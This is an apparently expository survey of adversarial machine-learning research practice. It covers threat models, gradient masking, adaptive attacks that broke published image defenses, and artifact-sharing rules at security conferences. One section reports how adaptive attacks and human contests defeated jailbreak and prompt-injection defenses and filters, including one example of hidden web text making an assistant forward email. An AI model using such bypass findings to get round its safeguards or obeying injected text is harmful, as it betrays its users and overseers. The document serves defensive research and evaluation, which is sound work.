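| Attacker | Wants any wrong answer; can change every color value by up to 8 steps | Who this is, why they want it, what they know about the model |
| Threat surfaces | The image as it enters the model | How the attacker gets at the image; the camera, cropping and compression that come before the model |
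| Generality | Nothing, since $L$ belongs to one model | Whether the same change fools other models |
| Practicality | Nothing | Whether the attack is worth the trouble, and whether an easier one exists |

Authors can fill these gaps in prose, and some do. The dispute is about whether a believable story exists to fill them with.

### Would anyone attack this way?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for one and did not find it. They found that well over fifty recent papers, mostly on defenses, used essentially the attacker above, and that many of those papers cited security as the motive. One of the critics was Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to popularise the formula. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

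- *Indistinguishable perturbation:* the attacker is stuck with a given input and may make only changes that nobody can see.
- *Content-preserving perturbation:* the attacker is stuck with a given input but may change it visibly if the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or add a border to get past a copyright detector, and the viewers won't mind.
- *Non-suspicious input:* anything goes if it looks or sounds normal to a person nearby.
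- *Content-constrained input:* anything goes if it carries a payload, such as an advertisement or a working virus.
- *Unconstrained input:* anything goes. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with a mask has nobody to fool but the phone.

The norm-bounded attacker is closest to the first of these, the only one for which Gilmer and colleagues could find no convincing real example. Making a change hard to notice often helps an attacker, but they found no case where the change had to be impossible to notice. The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Hardly anyone will see that a photograph has shifted sideways by one pixel, but the shift may change pixel values along every sharp edge by far more than 8 steps.

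They also examined the usual motivating stories. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which needs no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A driver who alters a number plate so that a camera misreads it may only prompt a human to review the case, so a spray or a retractable cover that hides the plate would work better.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Many defenses against norm-bounded attacks make this easier because they lower the model's accuracy on ordinary images. If a defense lowers that accuracy from 95% to 87%, the model gets 13 in every hundred images wrong instead of 5, which helps an attacker who relies on those errors.

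They also tested the best defense known at the time for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It had survived many attempts to break it within its norm limit. When they ignored the limit and altered only the background, leaving the digit readable, the defended model got every image wrong. Drawing a randomly angled line across the image also fooled the model, with a median of six tries and no knowledge of the model. This does not refute the designers' result, because they had never promised to stop either attack. But the defense would have done little for a company that wanted to stop people from posting banned pictures.

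### What attackers did instead

Gilmer and colleagues argued mostly from imagined scenarios. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta and Norton, added evidence from real systems in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022).

At Facebook, a spammer who posts a pornographic image has to get past four layers of defense. The first looks for automated behavior. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and the third whether it acts like a normal user, for example in how fast it posts. Only the last layer examines the image itself, using the kind of model that researchers attack. A spammer who gets blocked usually cannot tell which layer did it, and Facebook might respond by removing the post, banning the account, asking for a CAPTCHA or just waiting. The first layer would probably stop an attack that sends a model ten thousand slightly different images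 and reads the score after each.

In another case study, Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among 9,174 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain in July 2022 and passed to human analysts. They went through about 4,600 of these before they had 100 that looked as though someone might have designed them to fool the detector. Phishers had used simple tricks. They had restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the logo or other elements on 20, and left the name out on some.

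Apruzzese and colleagues concede that nobody can prove from a screenshot how the page was made. A bigger problem may be that they looked only at pages that left the detector unsure, whereas a very good adversarial example would make it confidently wrong and never reach an analyst. The study is good evidence that crude tricks are common and often work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent.

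The third case study concerns how to measure an attacker's effort. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams fully succeeded. The winners used 320 queries and the fourth-placed team used 9,982, so the winners did far better on the measure that researchers usually prefer. But the winners were two experts who finished on the last of 42 days, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished by day 12 with 608 queries. The winners spent some of the 42 days waiting to see how others did, so that figure overstates their effort. Even so, a criminal paying for labor might well prefer the third-placed attack, despite its extra queries.

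Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a threat model must specify what the attacker can see and do at every component of the system, and estimate costs for both the attacker and the defender. They would also drop the terms "white-box" and "black-box", because researchers use them inconsistently. One paper they quote uses "white-box" for an attacker who knows everything about a model except its training data, while another calls almost the same attacker "gray-box". They recommend stating instead whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component.

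They also warn against weakening the attacker just to seem realistic. An attacker who knows nothing about the model but carries out a very clever attack is not very believable if a blurred logo would be enough.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems in industry. Only 4.1% worked on a system where an outsider could both get the model and submit inputs to it, as the strongest image attacks assume. For attacks that require only submitting inputs, the figure was 34.6%. Researchers had also assumed too much access to training data. In a survey of poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues used, 13 of 16 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the data, but at most about 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources.

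The mismatch on queries is less damaging than it looks, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. Most of the black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of respondents allowed a number in that range. But about 16% set no limit, and in total roughly 24% allowed more than 1,000.

Grosse and colleagues still think the research is relevant. They conclude that all six attacks they studied can happen in practice, sometimes more easily than the papers assume. Nearly half of respondents took a model from a third party and trained it further, so an attacker could plant a backdoor in that model without touching the victim's data. Their survey dates from mid-2023 and excluded people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so its percentages are weak evidence about language-model assistants, which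 often take text from strangers in normal use.

How much realism matters to a defender depends on what mistakes cost. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model of accuracy $A$ with a robust one of accuracy $A-z$. A fraction $p$ of inputs are attacks. Every attack fools the ordinary model, and the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. If an ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack $c_a$, the two models are equally good when

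$$c_a\,p\,(A-z)=c_n\,(1-p)\,z.$$

With equal costs this reduces to $z=Ap$. In the example above, where a defense lowers accuracy from 95% to 87%, it is worthwhile only if more than 8.4% of all inputs are attacks. Few systems are attacked that often. But if a successful attack costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary error, one attack in about 1,100 inputs is enough to justify the defense. Raff and colleagues also point out that robust training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and they advise most companies against it. Their result depends heavily on the cost ratio, which readers cannot estimate if a paper doesn't describe its attacker.

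### What is the small problem good for?

The best reply to the critics is that a precisely limited attacker allows proofs. Consider a very simple classifier that computes a score $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and answers "stop sign" if the score is positive. The lowest score that an attacker can reach within the limit is exactly

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} f(x+\delta)=f(x)-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|.$$

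If a linear classifier gives an image a score of 3 and its weights add up to 50 in absolute value, then at $\varepsilon=8/255$ the attacker can lower the score by at most 1.57. The score stays positive, so the answer is still "stop sign" regardless of the attacker's knowledge or computing power. For deep networks the exact calculation is intractable in general, but researchers can sometimes prove a weaker bound of the same kind. Nobody knows how to prove anything similar about "every image that would not look suspicious to a security guard", because nobody can define that set mathematically.

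A fixed limit also makes results comparable, as the leaderboards show, and makes some mistakes easy to spot. An attacker with more knowledge or freedom can always imitate one with less. If a defense paper reports that a model resists the stronger attacker better than the weaker one, the stronger attack must have been run badly. Gilmer and colleagues call this "hardness inversion". A reader can detect it only if the paper defines both attackers exactly.

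A designer who assumes that attackers won't learn how a system works is relying on a secret, and secrets leak. Apruzzese and colleagues consider it appropriate for researchers to study the worst case, in which attackers have perfect knowledge and can break any system. Their only reservation is that companies have reason to deal with more common threats first.

Goodfellow, a co-author of the critical paper, defended some of the work in it. He disagreed with his co-authors about the test set attack, arguing that an error an attacker can easily find, repeat at will and transfer to other models is more dangerous than one that occurs at random. He suggested asking how often an attacker would have to be present for a defense to be worth its loss of accuracy. For one defense in the paper, it was at least 7.1% of the time. He also argued that work on small changes can be useful basic research when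 it reveals something about how networks function.

According to Gilmer and colleagues, an early paper by Goodfellow and others introduced the norm-bounded attacker as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate and whose solution might carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the solutions had mostly not carried over. This is a serious disappointment for anyone who hoped to secure a product this way, but the proofs can still be correct and the problem interesting. It is a mistake, though, to prove something about changes of 8 steps in pixel value and then claim in the introduction that self-driving cars are now safer. Gilmer and colleagues ask authors either to describe a realistic attacker or to give a reason other than security for studying small changes. Broadly, papers that describe a realistic attacker suit a security conference, while those with another motivation suit NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR.

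### Three hard cases

Suppose an attack works only for someone who has the complete model. At most companies in the survey by Grosse and colleagues, that would rule out outsiders. The authors could answer that some developers publish their models, or that changes found on a published model also fool private ones, which they would have to demonstrate. They could also name an insider or a thief, but then they would have to explain why someone who had broken into the company would bother with altered images. In a defense paper, full access is a much easier assumption to justify. A defense that holds against an attacker who knows everything will also hold against one with the same freedom of action who knows less, so the assumption that makes an attack look stronger than it is makes a defense look weaker. (What authors must do to test a defense against such an attacker is a subject of its own.)

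USENIX lists jailbreaks among the attacks in scope, and the practicality of a jailbreak by an ordinary user is hardly in doubt, since anyone with a chat window can type one. The norm-bounded formula doesn't apply, because the user writes the prompt from scratch and there is no original input to stay close to. Generality is harder to show than practicality, because a request that works on one chatbot may fail on others, or on the same one next month. The paper also has to state who is harmed, because a successful jailbreak gains the attacker nothing if the same text could have been found with a search engine.

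The hardest case is a weakness that no one has yet exploited. CCS asks for threat models that *could* occur in practice, and authors can often meet that standard before anyone has used the attack. Gilmer and colleagues discuss work by Nicholas Carlini and co-authors on voice commands that people hear as meaningless noise but that phones and speakers obey. Carlini and his co-authors could name a device, a way to reach it and a command worth giving it, whether or not anyone had tried the attack. Stating an attack's cost also helps readers judge whether it is realistic. If an attack takes 100,000 queries at a cent each, it costs $1,000. That may be too much for the intended crime today, but a reader can work out how far the price must fall for the attack to be worthwhile.

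However, requiring practicality probably excludes some early warnings, especially those that arrive before anyone has built the system that makes them dangerous. The CCS phrase "unlikely scenarios" is the riskiest wording, because a warning about the future often describes something that is unlikely now. Committees could read the phrase narrowly, but reviews are private, so outsiders cannot tell how committees read it. The paper by Szegedy and co-authors that set off most of this research might well have been out of scope under the present CCS rules, since Gilmer and colleagues note that such early observations had no security motivation.

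## What evidence must a defense paper give that its defense holds?

A single success can prove an attack paper's main claim. If hidden text on a web page makes an assistant forward somebody's email, the attack works, at least on that assistant. A defense paper makes a claim about every attack its threat model allows, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out this asymmetry. Since no experiment can try every attack, reviewers mostly have to judge how hard somebody has tried to break the defense.

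### Why old attacks prove little

Suppose a team defends a model that classifies the small CIFAR-10 photographs by rounding each color value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the picture reaches the model. The model classifies 85 of 100 test pictures correctly. The team then runs a standard attack, which calculates how a tiny change in each value would affect the loss. Since 118 and 119 both round to 112, a tiny change has no effect. The attack therefore has no direction in which to change the picture, and the team reports a robust accuracy of 85%.

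A second team knows about the filter. It works out the directions from the model alone and then moves every value by the permitted 8 steps. A value of 118 becomes 126, which the filter rounds to 128, so the model's input changes by 16. The model gets 5 of the 100 pictures right. These numbers are invented, but real defenses have failed in much the same way.

Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, $R$. The first test correctly shows that $R$ is at most 85%, and the second correctly shows that it is at most 5%. The first team mistook its very loose upper bound for an estimate of $R$.

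*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that researchers developed and tuned existing attacks on existing defenses, so these attacks may fail on a new defense for reasons unrelated to security. After designing a defense, researchers therefore have to try as hard as they can to break it. Random testing isn't enough, because an attacker will deliberately search for inputs that make the system fail. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

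Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing a defense against an attacker who does not know how it works, since stopping that attacker is a bare minimum. A defender may still keep something like a password secret, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

### Gradient masking

In the rounding example, the defense hid the gradient that the standard attack needed but left the model as easy to fool as before. Researchers call this gradient masking. It can happen by accident, when training produces a model whose gradients point in useless directions, or because of the defense's design. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a design can cause it. The defense may include a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. It may behave randomly, so that each measurement of the gradient differs. It may also run so many computations in a row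 that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes.

The best-known early case is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* and presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2016. On one of their networks, it cut the success rate of an attack from 95% to less than 0.5%, and they noted that it reduced the gradients by a factor of $10^{30}$.

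A simplified version shows how that could happen without any gain in security. Suppose a model chooses between two labels and the correct label's score leads by $m$. If somebody multiplies all the scores by $k$, the usual loss and the size of its slope are

$$L=\log\left(1+e^{-km}\right),\qquad \left|\frac{dL}{dm}\right|=\frac{k}{1+e^{km}}.$$

With a lead of 3, the slope is about 0.05 when $k=1$ and about $7\times10^{-32}$ when $k=25$, which a computer may well round to zero. But multiplying every score by 25 never changes which score is highest, so the model gives the same answer to every image as before, and the same altered images fool it.

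Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that distillation had enlarged the network's scores. They shrank the scores during the attack and made two other small changes. The attack made the network classify handwritten digits as whatever they chose 96.4% of the time, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. They concluded that the defense was no better than having no defense.

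The same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense still stopped two existing attacks, including the one from their original tests. Both findings can be true, since neither of those attacks took account of the defense. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), they acknowledged that attackers could now evade the method, discussed gradient masking and proposed a new variant.

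### The main checks

Papernot and Carlini were both among the nine people who wrote the 2019 guidance. It contains a long checklist meant for reviewers as well as authors. In the order in which a team might use them, the main checks are:

1. *State the threat model.* It should cover the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and assume that the attacker knows how the defense works.
2. *Report accuracy without an attack.* If the defense rejects suspicious inputs, the paper should also show how many ordinary inputs it rejects at different settings.
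3. *Attack the whole defense.* The team should adapt the attack to the defense, and should not rely only on an attack it used in training. A quick one-step attack is never enough by itself.
4. *Let the attack finish.* If doubling the number of steps makes the attack more successful, the original number was too small.
5. *Vary the size limit.* A larger limit should always help the attacker, and with a large enough one the model should do no better than guessing.
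6. *Compare strong attacks with weak ones.* An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, and one that uses the gradient should beat one that does not. Ten thousand or more random changes to an image should almost never fool the model where a good attack has failed.
7. *Take the defense apart.* The attack should work on the same model without the defense. If the defense is random, it should also work when the team fixes the random choices.

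Most of the tests expected of a defense paper check whether its attacks work properly. If an attack that uses the model's gradient does worse than one that doesn't, the most likely cause is gradient masking. Average success rates can hide this, so Carlini and colleagues also recommend comparing attacks image by image.

They warn readers not to follow the checklist mechanically, because its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". Some of the strongest defenses of the time did not satisfy every item, and a useless defense might satisfy them all. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers the checklist point by point in its appendix, and shows both the benefit and the risk of doing so. The paper tests its defense against random search and an attack designed for its own model, which is useful evidence. But where the checklist asks for a precise threat model, the paper mainly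 lists features that its defense does not have, and says almost nothing about an attacker.

### Two studies of image defenses

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the model. They excluded two defenses with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Seven of the nine depended on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that each defense's designers had set. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. Where a defense also used adversarial training, which trains a model on altered images, these figures are for the defense without it. The two defenses that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training and kept 47% and 15% accuracy.

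The study was close to a complete survey of one conference in one year, so it is much better evidence than a collection of striking failures. It appeared at another machine learning conference, ICML 2018.

By 2020, authors had largely taken the advice to test their defenses with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers, almost all of which had included adaptive attacks, and broke every one.

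The attacks in "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" were consistently simpler than those in the original defense papers and used only well-known tools. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that worked on an earlier defense, without considering what changes it would need to defeat the new one. Others maximised a loss that was a poor measure of success, so even a perfect search could have ended with an image the model still classified correctly. Several defenses combined a new idea with adversarial training, and in many of these cases the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone.

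Tramèr and colleagues contacted all the designers in advance. All but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not answer. Reviewers at three conferences had accepted thirteen papers whose attacks standard methods could improve, so the statement "we evaluated against adaptive attacks" is weak evidence that a defense holds. The study does not show that every defense from those years fails, because Tramèr and colleagues picked defenses to illustrate different ideas. They concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses.

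### Defenses for language models

When researchers moved on to jailbreaks and prompt injection, many went back to testing defenses against fixed lists of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) consider this testing worse than it was for image models a decade earlier. They attacked twelve defenses, most of which were originally reported to stop almost every attack. Depending on the defense, they used gradients, a program that rewrites the most successful attempts, or a language model trained to write attacks by being rewarded for successful ones. They also ran a contest with more than 500 people.

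| Defense | Method | Where it appeared | Result of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Preprint | Over 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Online guide | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | NeurIPS 2024 | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against attacks | NeurIPS 2024 | 100% |
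| StruQ | Trains the model against attacks | USENIX Security 2025 | Success in every case tried |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against attacks | Preprint | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Company releases | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | ACL 2025, a language-processing conference | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | IEEE S&P 2025 | Bypassed in every case |
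| MELON | Runs the assistant twice and compares its actions | ICML 2025 | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks succeeded far less often. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the first two defenses, and the MetaSecAlign paper had reported 2%. The table cannot be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues kept each paper's own tests, which differ a lot. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so the results show that the defenses can be broken but not how little computing power that would take.

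The human contestants succeeded in every scenario. On a subset that allows a direct comparison, the rewriting program succeeded 69% of the time and the humans 100%. The human figure is collective, so one success among hundreds of contestants was enough. Still, Nasr and colleagues advise authors to spend some time attacking their own defense by hand and to make it easy for others to try.

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper at ICML 2026, explains why such tests are getting harder to do well. With an image classifier, everybody agrees on what counts as a mistake and how far the attacker may alter the picture, but "harmful" text has no formal definition and the attacker may type anything. Searching over words is also much less efficient than following a gradient over pixels, so the best attacks often come from people.

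Even scoring the results is difficult. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If a defense filters answers with a similar model, it may score nearly perfectly only because the filter blocks whatever the judge would have marked as harmful, while both miss the same dangerous answers. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so another team may not be able to repeat the test.

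Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say there has been little progress against the worst case. They also respond to the argument that the field has become harder because it finally deals with real problems. They agree that showing a real vulnerability is worthwhile even when nobody can define the harm exactly, but want work that aims at scientific understanding to choose precisely defined problems.

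*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language-model defenses on several models, using automated adaptive prompt injection. The attacker is much weaker, seeing only whether an attempt worked and having six rounds to improve the attack. On GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, switching from AgentDojo's fixed attack to the adaptive one raised the success rate from 0% to 28% against PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, another filter. The rate was 52.4% without any defense, so the filters did help. But with PIGuard, assistants completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks.

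PIGuard's results illustrate how an attack gives only an upper bound on a defense's robustness. Ma and colleagues measured a success rate of 0% with the fixed attack and 28% with their adaptive one, and Nasr and colleagues reached 71%. The two studies used different models and gave their attackers different information, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the 0% result alone would have been badly misleading.

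A defense paper also has to report how often the attack succeeds without the defense, because that rate can already be low. On another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defense.

Defenses that limit what the assistant may do held up better than those that try to recognise malicious text. CaMeL, which limits the assistant, tracks the source of each piece of data and blocks risky actions that depend on untrusted text. It gave the best protection overall, but reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models. ROPE, another defense of this kind, also did well, with a smaller loss of completed tasks. Ma and several colleagues designed ROPE themselves, so an independent test would be worth having. Some of them also co-designed PIGuard, which makes their unfavourable result for it more convincing.

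In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers have tested such action-limiting defenses mostly on fixed attacks, as they did with filters before the filters failed. They ran a small adaptive test of one such defense, Progent. Progent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and their adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The 2019 checklist suggests caution here, because an adaptive attack that does worse than a fixed one may be a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues used one hand-written template on a small model and say that stronger attacks have yet to be tried. Ma and colleagues reached a success rate of 7.7% against Progent on a different model, which is still low.

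The number of attempts also matters. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded about 99% of the time with a hundred attempts, so some cases were probably much harder than others. A paper that gave only the one-attempt rate would make the model seem far safer than it was against an attacker who kept trying.

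### Do security reviewers enforce this better?

The evidence doesn't clearly support the common claim among researchers that security reviewers, who think about attackers for a living, are better at rejecting badly tested defenses. Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues studied image defenses only from machine learning conferences, so their results can't show whether security conferences do better. The table of language-model defenses includes two from the leading security conferences and three from machine learning conferences, and all five failed.

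The security conferences have also accepted a series of image defenses that were later broken. Defensive distillation was the first well-known one. A year after publishing it, the same conference published *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, in which Carlini and Wagner broke it with stronger attacks and advised designers to test against those attacks.

*MagNet* (2017), published at ACM CCS, describes a defense with one part that rejects images unlike its training images and another that moves the remaining images closer to typical ones. Its designers expected it to generalise well because they had not built it around any particular attack. This was reasonable for attacks that ignore MagNet, but it gives no assurance about attacks that take MagNet into account. The designers claimed protection only from attackers who know the design but not the trained parameters. Carlini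 and Wagner kept to this condition by training their own copies and finding images that fooled those. They report in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) that MagNet only slightly increased the size of the image changes needed for a successful attack.

The most troubling example is Sabre, which the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted for 2024. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, shows that readers could have found the problem without running any code. One of its graphs has the model classifying more than 60% of handwritten digits correctly when the attacker may change each pixel by 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). But every pixel is within 0.5 of mid-gray:

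$$|x_i-0.5|\le 0.5\quad\text{whenever } 0\le x_i\le 1.$$

The attacker could therefore replace every picture with the same plain gray square. The model has to give that square one answer, which is right for only one digit in ten, so no defense can score much above 10%. The paper also reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% with one. Sabre's designers explained that their method removes noise, which improves accuracy. Carlini answered that, if so, leaving the image alone would be a stronger attack than any they had tried.

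The cause was a bug in the test code. When Carlini corrected one line, accuracy fell to 0%. The designers replied that the code they had released was incomplete, and sent a version with a new component, which they said they had left out of the paper for lack of space and because it was not fundamental. Carlini broke that version too by changing one line. He then waited six weeks for a further fix and asked the program chairs for help, without success, so he published his account. Three weeks later the designers sent new code, which he broke by disabling one line. His technical paper, *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), quotes a reply in which the designers say that designing adaptive attacks is outside the scope of their work. Most defense papers since 2020 have at least accepted responsibility for designing such attacks.

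Carlini describes an earlier case at that conference, a 2023 defense paper that reported an attack success rate of about 30% when each pixel could change by 2.5 on the same scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 1, an attacker can already replace any image with any other.

These cases show that security conferences do not reliably catch weak evaluations. They do not show how security conferences compare with machine learning conferences, because Carlini and others chose which papers to attack and nobody has counted the defenses that survived. Carlini offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke a new image defense from the four main security conferences before he did, and left out machine learning conferences because they had "too many of those". That fits the common belief that security conferences are better at catching weak evaluations, but machine learning conferences also publish far more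 papers. A fair comparison would take a random sample of defenses from both kinds of conference and put the same effort into attacking each one.

### What can a reviewer require and check?

None of the seven conferences seems to explicitly require adaptive attacks in its published criteria for 2026 or 2027. Tramèr and colleagues call them the "de facto standard", which is roughly right, since reviewers expect them and authors know it. CCS comes closest to a written rule by requiring that the evaluation match the threat model. If the threat model includes an attacker who knows about the defense, attacks that ignore the defense don't meet that requirement. At ICML, a reviewer would have to raise the same objection under soundness, and a lenient reviewer may not raise it.

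An explicit rule requiring an adaptive attack would help, but probably less than it seems, because nearly all of the thirteen teams whose defenses the 2020 study examined could have ticked a box saying they had used one. A more useful rule would require authors to explain which part of their defense they expected to stop existing attacks, how they changed the attack to get around that part, and what happened.

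A reviewer with several papers to read cannot build a new attack for each. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defenses as they did evaluating them. But a reviewer can still check the reported figures for signs of a faulty evaluation. Accuracy should never be higher under attack than without one, and it should keep falling as the limit on the perturbation's size grows, until it is no better than chance. A weaker attack should not beat a stronger one, and each attack should run until it stops improving. These checks would have caught the problems in Sabre, but they will not catch a subtle failure, such as a loss function that looks sensible but is the wrong one.

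Carlini thinks the reviewers of the 2023 and 2024 papers either lacked the expertise or had too much to read. A reviewer without the expertise can at least ask for an expert to review the paper, as a non-specialist would if asked to review a claimed proof of a famous theorem.

Software may take over some of the work of testing defenses. Carlini gave a language model the 2019 checklist, and it found flaws in the Sabre paper. *AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, measures whether language models can break published image defenses by themselves. AutoDojo already automates part of the search for prompt injections, which suggests that the 2020 verdict against automation was too pessimistic, at least for text. A reviewer learns something important if such a program breaks a defense, but if it fails, the defense's true robust accuracy may still be much lower than the measured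 one.

### The case for proofs

A certified defense avoids this problem by proving a lower bound. Suppose a team proves that no allowed change can alter the model's correct answer on 40 of 100 test images, while its best attack leaves 55 correct. Then

$$40\%\le R\le 55\%,$$

and no future attack within the limit can bring the figure below 40%. Reviewers no longer need to guess how hard the authors tried, although they do need to check the proof and the code that applies it. Carlini and colleagues say that proofs are preferable to tests alone, where they are possible.

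The guarantee covers only the images in the test, not new ones, and only the stated kind of change. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) mentions a "Shadow Attack" on certified defenses, which makes changes that are large by the usual measure but hard for a person to see. The theorem remains true because it never covered such changes, but a "certified" defense is not necessarily safe against them.

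Defenses with proofs also perform much worse than those without. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that the best defenses without proofs often seemed more robust by orders of magnitude. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still finds no defense that comes with a proof, works on large models and protects against the attacks that matter in practice. Adversarial training has survived adaptive attacks, but it works poorly on large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and does not carry over to other kinds of attack.

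Rando and colleagues see little hope of similar proofs for language models while nobody can define the forbidden output or the set of allowed attacks. Guarantees about a system's actions are easier to prove. If software outside the model blocks every payment to an account number that came from an untrusted web page, the payment is blocked however the page is worded. Ma and colleagues claim this kind of protection for CaMeL and ROPE, provided someone has written the right policy. The guarantee also depends on labelling data correctly. Narisetty and colleagues note that these systems generally trust whatever the user enters, so they will trust a malicious message if an attacker persuades the user to paste it in.

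## What must authors share and disclose?

Carlini could trace Sabre's impossible results to a bug because he had the code. The code, data, models and scripts behind a paper's results are its *artifacts*. A conference can ask authors to share them with reviewers, publish them, or let a separate committee try them out, and it can ask for any one of these without the others. A team might let reviewers run its attack on a bank's chatbot but not want anyone else to have it, and reviewers may never open the code that another team publishes.

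### USENIX from 2025 to 2027

USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2024) introduced sharing by default for the 2025 symposium, which required authors to publish their artifacts or justify in detail why they could not. Authors could wait until after acceptance to share them. In the first review cycle, decisions came out on December 11, 2024, and artifacts were due by January 16. Reviewers could therefore accept a defense before anyone outside the team had seen its code. The chairs could reject papers that broke the policy, and could bar authors from future cycles if they promised to share artifacts but didn't.

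For 2026, USENIX moved the deadline for sharing artifacts forward to the day of submission, so that reviewers could use them in their evaluation. Every paper needed an "Open Science" appendix that listed the artifacts and explained how to access them. Authors could withhold some for reasons such as a restrictive licence, a risk to people they had studied, or the danger that someone would use an attack before defenses were in place. Reviewers decided whether to accept the reason. According to USENIX's separate call for artifacts, if they rejected it, the authors had to share the artifacts or USENIX would not publish the paper. Authors with a good reason for withholding one artifact still had to share the others, so a team with a confidential dataset had to publish its code.

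The 2027 rules keep the appendix and give authors three days after the paper deadline to remove identifying details and upload the files. USENIX now also asks authors to show reviewers, if at all possible, even the artifacts they will never publish, and to mark these in the appendix. In the 2026 call, USENIX mostly assumed that reviewers would not see artifacts that authors could not publish. This is probably the most useful change of the three years for attack papers, because authors have the best reasons to withhold artifacts when an attack is dangerous, and reviewers need to check those attacks as much as any others.

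### The other security conferences

ACM CCS adopted much the same policy for 2026. If a paper's contribution depends on an implementation, an experiment or a dataset, as in nearly every attack or defense paper, authors must give reviewers the artifacts or convincingly explain why they are missing. In its second review cycle, CCS tried a three-day grace period for files hosted at an anonymous web address. After that, CCS desk-rejected a paper if its artifact was empty or "dubious", or if the files changed again.

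The grace period does not apply to the paper. Suppose a team finds a bug while cleaning up its code the day after the deadline, and fixing it lowers the defense's robust accuracy from 62% to 48%. The team cannot correct the paper, and CCS requires the artifacts to match the paper's results, so it has to withdraw.

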